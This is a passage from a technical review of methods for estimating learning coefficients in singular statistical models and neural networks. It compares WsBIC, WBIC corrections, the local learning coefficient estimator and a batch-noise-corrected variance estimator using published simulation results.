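Imai's version of the singular BIC, the widely applicable singular BIC (WsBIC), replaces each λ_ij with an estimate and sets every multiplicity to 1. Four candidate models require estimating ten coefficients. Using 100 data sets per coefficient takes 1,000 MCMC runs, though one can reuse the results for other data.

Setting m to 1 drops the term (m − 1) log log n, which would have favoured the larger model. When m is 2 and n is 50, the missing term is 1.36. The variance estimator's downward bias partly offsets this error, because an underestimate of 0.23, the average for the starred cases above, reduces the penalty by 0.9.

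Imai ran 200 simulations at each sample size (n = 10, 20 and 50). In reduced-rank regression, WsBIC selected ranks about as well as the singular BIC with exact coefficients, and both did better than WBIC. In the binomial mixture simulations, the true model had two components, and the candidates had one to four. WsBIC and the singular BIC with the tighter bounds did best, the singular BIC with the looser bounds did slightly worse, and WBIC did poorly in small samples. However, WBIC depends on the whole prior. Drton and Plummer, who also compared it with the singular BIC on rank selection, note that tuning the prior could improve its results.

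Good model selection is only weak evidence that the estimated coefficients are accurate. Drton and Plummer proved that, under standard conditions on the likelihood, the singular BIC finds the smallest true model in large samples with any coefficients that increase with the size of the model and the size of the true submodel. Imai also stresses this ordering and recommends recomputing any estimates that violate it. Averaging over many data sets makes violations unlikely.

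Imai also used WsBIC to estimate how many groups of cormorants, with different chances of being seen, the Vorsø colony contained. The data covered 128 birds, each observed between 1 and 21 times in 30 visits in 1994. BIC and WBIC selected two groups, and WsBIC selected three. If there are really two groups, the coefficient for the three-group model is 1.84 in WsBIC and 2.5 in BIC, which makes WsBIC's penalty 3.2 lower on the log scale at this sample size. The third group makes up 5.5% of the fitted mixture, or about seven birds. Imai suggests that BIC and WBIC may have missed it because it is so small. That is possible, but nobody knows the true number of groups, so we can't tell from this example which criterion was right.

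### Correcting WBIC

In the companion preprint, Imai traces WBIC's error to the singular fluctuation and also proposes correcting WBIC by adding an estimate of ν(β) from the same draws. On the normal mixture with 200 observations, the correction raises the average from 287.81 to 288.40, compared with 288.84 from direct integration. This removes a little over half of the error, as it also does with 50 observations.

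Correcting WBIC does not necessarily improve model comparison. Imai also tested the correction on two regressions that predict the strength of 42 pieces of pine from their density, one with an adjustment for resin and one without. The exact free energies are 310.13 and 301.70. WBIC gives 308.09 and 299.33, and the corrected version gives closer values of 310.10 and 300.83. But the choice between the models depends on the difference between their free energies, which is 8.42 exactly, 8.77 by WBIC and 9.27 after the correction, so the correction more than doubles the error in the difference.

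### An estimator based on the empirical loss

Takio and Suzuki return to the problem that the variance estimator avoids, the unknown baseline nL_n(w₀). They replace it with an observable quantity, the empirical loss:

T_n = −(1/n) Σ log r(X_i),

where r(x) is the predictive density, the mean of p(x|w) over the ordinary posterior. Their estimator is

λ̂ = (WBIC − nT_n)/log n.

It is consistent, with the same error rate as the other two. A full explanation of its accuracy is left to future work, but Watanabe's expansions suggest why the bias is small. On average, nT_n equals the baseline plus λ − 2ν(1), and WBIC equals the baseline plus λ log n − ν(β), so the bias is about (2ν(1) − ν(β) − λ)/log n. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν and λ both equal d/2 and these terms cancel. In a singular model they need not cancel exactly, but the remainder can still be small.

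Their main test is the Poisson mixture on which they compared temperature gaps, with 750 observations and λ = 0.75. Imai's estimator had a bias of 0.004 and a variance of 0.017, compared with 0.008 and 0.004 for theirs. The difference in bias means little, because the mean of Imai's estimator over the 300 data sets they describe has a standard error of about 0.008. The difference in variance is large, though their estimator needs draws at β = 1 as well as at 1/log n, which normally means two MCMC runs. Even if one used two runs for Imai's estimator and averaged over two data sets, its variance would be 0.0086, still twice theirs.

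Some of the printed mean squared errors for the two-temperature estimator are wrong. With β₂ at 3/log n, 5/log n and 1,000/log n, the printed values are 0.067, 0.013 and 0.014, but the printed biases and variances imply 0.012, 0.008 and 0.011. The first correction matters most because the printed error is almost four times that of Imai's estimator (0.017), while the corrected error is lower. After correction, all three settings have lower errors than Imai's estimator, which agrees with the normal-mixture results at n = 1,000. The two-temperature estimator does worse only when the temperatures are close together, with β₂ at 1.5/log n, where its error is 0.054.

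Takio and Suzuki also tested the estimators when MCMC fails. They fitted a four-component normal mixture to 1,500 observations from N(0, 1), for which λ = 1.25, using 4,000 MCMC iterations. In one run, Imai's estimator gave 4.07 and theirs gave 1.59, and a plot of the log-likelihood showed a problem with the chain. In the runs just before and after it, Imai's estimator gave 1.31 and 1.27. These values are far closer to 1.25 than the 1.66 Imai found for four binomial components, which is another reason to suspect the improper prior.

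To study the effect, they added 50 artificial outliers to 4,000 ordinary draws and moved them steadily further away. The error grew with the square of the distance for Imai's estimator and in proportion to the distance for theirs, as expected, since Imai's uses a variance and theirs a mean. If the outliers lie 50 log-likelihood units below the other draws, Imai's estimate rises by about 0.57 and theirs by 0.08. At 100 units the increases are 2.3 and 0.17. This sensitivity is useful where λ is already known, because a wildly wrong variance estimate then reveals a faulty chain. Following a suggestion by Watanabe, Imai proposes using known values of λ to check MCMC in singular models.

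Liu and Suzuki's model-selection criterion, nT_n + λ log n, was the first to combine the empirical loss with an estimated λ. When λ is known, the criterion differs from nL_n(w₀) + λ log n only by a bounded amount. When λ is unknown, they substitute the two-temperature estimate, which in one reduced-rank regression was 6.33 when the true value was 6. The criterion multiplies any such error by log n, and its own error then grows like √(log n), as WBIC's does. If Takio and Suzuki's estimate replaces λ, nT_n cancels and the criterion becomes WBIC. WsBIC avoids this circularity because its coefficients come from separate simulated data, where averaging can reduce the random error.

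## The variance estimator and neural networks

### Why networks need a local coefficient

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms in a neural network during training. The training loss is a poor guide to this, because a network can reorganize internally while its loss barely changes. Researchers therefore want a measure of complexity that they can track from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) to the next. The global λ is unsuitable because it has one value for the whole model, regardless of which weights training has reached.

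Lau and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient (LLC) for this purpose. It is the exponent in the volume law when only parameters in a small ball around a local minimum w* are counted. The two-component normal mixture with data from N(0, 1) shows how the LLC can differ from the global λ. Where both means are 0, the LLC is 3/4. At α = 1, μ₁ = 0 and any non-zero μ₂, the loss is quadratic in 1 − α and μ₁ and flat in μ₂, so the LLC is 1. Both parameters give the correct distribution, and the global λ is the smaller value, 3/4.

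Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy in ResNet18, an image classifier, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, cite several studies, including work on language models of up to 100 million parameters, in which changes in the LLC during training coincide with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour.

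### The LLC estimator and its origin

To keep the samples near w*, Lau and colleagues add a Gaussian tether to the tempered posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n.

A larger γ holds the samples closer to w*. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss:

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

Ordinary MCMC would need the gradient over the full data set at every step, which takes too much computation for large networks. The estimate for these networks uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) instead. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the weights slightly back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. The batch's loss, already calculated for the gradient, also serves as an estimate of L_n(w). A run therefore takes about as much computation as the same number of training steps.

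The formula comes from WBIC. Near w*, the free energy is approximately nL_n(w*) + λ log n. Solving for λ and replacing the free energy with a WBIC sampled around w* gives the estimator. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the tethered version recovers the LLC for suitable γ.

Imai's estimator is four years older but is not the source of this formula. Lau and colleagues cite both of Imai's preprints only once in their discussion of related work, among papers that explored "improvements or alternatives" to WBIC. The two estimators are related in that both start from Watanabe's expansion of the mean loss. Imai removes the unknown baseline by differentiating, while Lau and colleagues replace it with the loss at w*. They also remark that estimating the learning coefficient amounts to measuring a heat capacity, but strictly speaking, this describes Imai's variance better than their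 own formula, which is β times a mean excess energy.

### How reliable LLC estimates are

The first tests used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinearity in between. Miki Aoyagi had already derived a formula for their global λ. Lau and colleagues generated about 100 random networks at each of several sizes, from a thousand parameters to ten million, and 54 with about 100 million. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range, both at exact minima and at weights found by training, so using the trained weights as the baseline seemed to do no harm.

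These tests estimated the LLC at randomly chosen global minima but compared the results with Aoyagi's formula, which gives the smallest LLC among all global minima. The authors acknowledged this weakness. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the reference values were therefore only lower bounds. They built a stricter benchmark from minima whose own LLC is known exactly, and used it to compare five samplers.

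Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Plain SGLD also consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima. SGLD with RMSProp, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, though it overestimated the LLC at less degenerate minima. In a small transformer whose true LLC is unknown, the RMSProp version failed visibly when the step was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers.

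Existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows no faster than some limit, typically a linear rate. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly, and the typical proof does not apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the sampler's success near a minimum as an open theoretical problem.

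Small models can also give poor results. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* compares exact coefficients with SGLD estimates for polynomial networks with two parameters and one to five layers. Every estimate the sampler returned was too low. The shortfall was 9.7% for one layer, where λ = 3/4, and 75.2% for five layers with quadratic activations, where λ = 3/124. The comparison used only one sampler setting, so tuning might have reduced the errors. However, the tether would cause some shortfall even with a perfect sampler. For the loss w⁴⁰, with γ = 1 and nβ = 1,000, exact sampling gives an estimate about a fifth below the true value of 1/40, because the loss is so flat that the tether partly determines where the samples fall.

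A similar effect may explain a puzzling result in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). The estimated LLCs for polynomial regression, a regular model, fell below half the parameter count. The paper suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval makes the model singular, but it doesn't, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. More probably, many combinations of coefficients affected the loss so weakly that 500 observations could not outweigh the tether. The polynomials of the highest degrees, close to 1,000, also had more coefficients than observations. For low-rank linear networks, the estimates followed the predicted quadratic curve, but with coefficients 13–14% below the theoretical values.

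The results also depend on the tether's strength, γ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for a single trained model changed log-linearly with γ. A true LLC does not depend on γ, so estimates are comparable only when they use the same settings. Such comparisons are enough for many purposes, since researchers often care more about changes during training than about absolute values.

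Choosing the sampler's settings is still laborious. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes tuning the sampler on deep linear networks with known LLCs before using it for other measurements. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes searching over step sizes, nβ and γ until sampling looked healthy at every selected checkpoint, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

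### Mean or variance

The LLC estimator multiplies any error in its baseline, L_n(w*), by nβ. With 60,000 training examples, nβ is about 5,450, so a baseline that is off by 0.001 shifts the estimate by more than 5. In the middle of training, the weights are usually not at a minimum, so the sampler can drift to places where the loss is lower than at w*, and the estimate can turn negative. Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverged runs by hand in their ResNet18 experiments, and noted that such cases were rare.

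A variance needs no baseline and is never negative, but it takes more draws to estimate. Let y be β times the excess loss. In the Gamma picture, y has shape λ and rate 1, so its mean and variance are both λ and its fourth central moment is 3λ² + 6λ. Suppose we have S independent draws and know the baseline. The average of y then has variance λ/S. The sample variance of y has a variance of about

(3λ² + 6λ − λ²)/S = (2λ² + 6λ)/S.

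The variance estimator needs 2λ + 6 times as many draws for the same precision. This factor is 7.5 for λ = 0.75 and 2,006 for λ = 1,000.

The second figure sounds worse than it is, because at λ = 1,000 a single draw already gives the mean-based estimate a relative error of only 3%. The variance estimator needs about 2,000 draws to match that, but only 200 for an error of 10%, which is often good enough. These counts assume independent draws, though, and successive SGLD steps are highly correlated, so a run of a few thousand steps may be equivalent to far fewer than 200 independent draws.

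Batch noise is a more serious problem. The loss on a random batch equals the full loss plus an error with mean zero. These errors average out over a long run in the LLC estimator, but not in the variance estimator, because the variance of the batch loss is the variance of the full loss plus the variance of the error. The estimator multiplies both variances by (nβ)².

Some studies of neural networks avoid batch noise. Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks to solve a heat equation by penalizing violations of the equation. The paper mentions Imai's estimator as an alternative but uses the LLC estimator of Lau and colleagues. Some estimates were small or negative early in training, but the estimates settled at about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed, although the network has 20,601 parameters. For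 these estimates, the paper always computed the loss on the same 256 points and used a full-gradient MCMC method instead of SGLD, so the same draws would have given Imai's estimate without further sampling.

The value of 9.5 describes the network at a very coarse scale. Barajas-Solano assumed errors with a standard deviation of 1, which allowed the sampled networks to violate the equation by about 0.6 on average, or roughly 150 times as much as a trained network. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 often made the estimates negative, and a variance estimate would have been a useful check here.

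### Subtracting the batch noise

Cai applies Imai's formula to neural networks and corrects it for batch noise. The shift-invariant variance estimator (SIVE) evaluates the loss on N fresh batches at each sampled set of weights. The spread among these N losses can only come from batch noise, so it shows how much noise remains in their average. With t = nβ, the estimate is

t² × (variance of the averages across states − mean of s²/N),

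where s² is the variance among the N losses at one state. With N = 2, this is essentially the covariance between the two batches' losses, from which independent errors drop out. Cai proves that the correction is unbiased for whatever path the sampler took, even if the sampler has not converged. It does not correct errors in the path itself.

The first test uses t = 10,000 and the loss u², for which λ = 0.5, with a hidden constant and artificial noise added. The noise should add 6.25 to the variance estimate. Over five runs, the uncorrected estimate averaged 6.83 and SIVE averaged 0.58. The exact value for this sampler is 0.554 rather than 0.5, because its finite steps spread the samples slightly too widely. On the loss u²v², SIVE gave 0.43, close to the 0.425 that exact sampling would give.

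The mean-based method that Cai tests without knowing the baseline gave 11.0, but this is a weak comparison because the method uses the lowest noisy loss seen during the run as its baseline, which is bound to be too low. The LLC estimator instead uses the loss at w*, which would have worked well at a true minimum. But in this test the tether is centred on u = 0.2, where the loss is 0.04 above the minimum. Using that point as the baseline would lower the estimate by 400, to about −399.

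Cai then trained five small networks for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran the sampler five times at each checkpoint. The averages over the five networks were as follows.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.793 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| Uncorrected variance | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
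| SIVE | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| Mean-based estimate, baseline at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |

At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. SIVE was lowest between epochs 37 and 49 in all five networks, then rose 28–39% by epoch 100. The uncorrected variance fell over the last 60 epochs in every network because the noise shrank faster than SIVE rose. The mean-based estimate also rose late in training, but it had been rising since epoch 1, so it had no turning point.

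The noise was this large even though Cai used 512 batches of 64 images at every step. With a single batch of 64, the noise term at epoch 40 would have been about 318,000, compared with a signal of 180. Anyone who put the batch losses from an ordinary SGLD run straight into Imai's formula would therefore measure almost only noise. On MNIST, a simpler remedy is to evaluate all 60,000 training images at every second step. This would remove the noise completely and take slightly less computation, since the 512 batches already contain 32,768 images. SIVE should be more useful for data sets that are too large to evaluate in full.

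### What the corrected variance measures

Cai does not call the result an LLC, and the experiments support this caution. At epoch 100, SIVE is 70, 228, 564 and 894 when the tether's radius is 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times its standard value, whereas an LLC would not change with the radius. The standard radius is also large, equal to the root-mean-square size of the network's weights. The sampled weights moved almost exactly as far as the tether alone would allow, so the data hardly constrained them in most directions.

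A slope in the loss is enough to make SIVE positive. Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is a tilted plane with gradient g, and the tether has radius h. SIVE then equals t²h²‖g‖² and the mean-based estimate equals −t²h²‖g‖², even though a tilted plane has no minimum and therefore no LLC. The opposite signs of the two estimates at epoch 1 fit this pattern.

Slope might also explain part of the late rise. The rise appears in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. But when Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss at the standard radius, the average change from epoch 40 to epoch 100 was −65 instead of +48, and only two of the five networks still showed a rise. This subtraction is unreliable, because the linear part is strongly correlated with the rest. All these results come from one small architecture and one data set.

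### Software

DevInterp, a Python library for developmental interpretability from the research group Timaeus, does not appear to offer a variance estimator of λ. Its listed features include estimating the LLC and storing the loss on each token for every sample. Users could calculate Imai's variance from the stored losses if every sample used the same data or if they subtracted the batch noise. Cai has published separate code for SIVE.

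The library also computes susceptibilities, which measure how the sampled distribution responds to a small change in the data. They are covariances over the same kind of tethered distribution. Imai's variance is closely related, since it measures how the mean total loss responds when all the data gain weight equally. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimated susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. Researchers are thus already estimating quantities similar to Imai's variance for much larger networks than Cai's, though for a different purpose.
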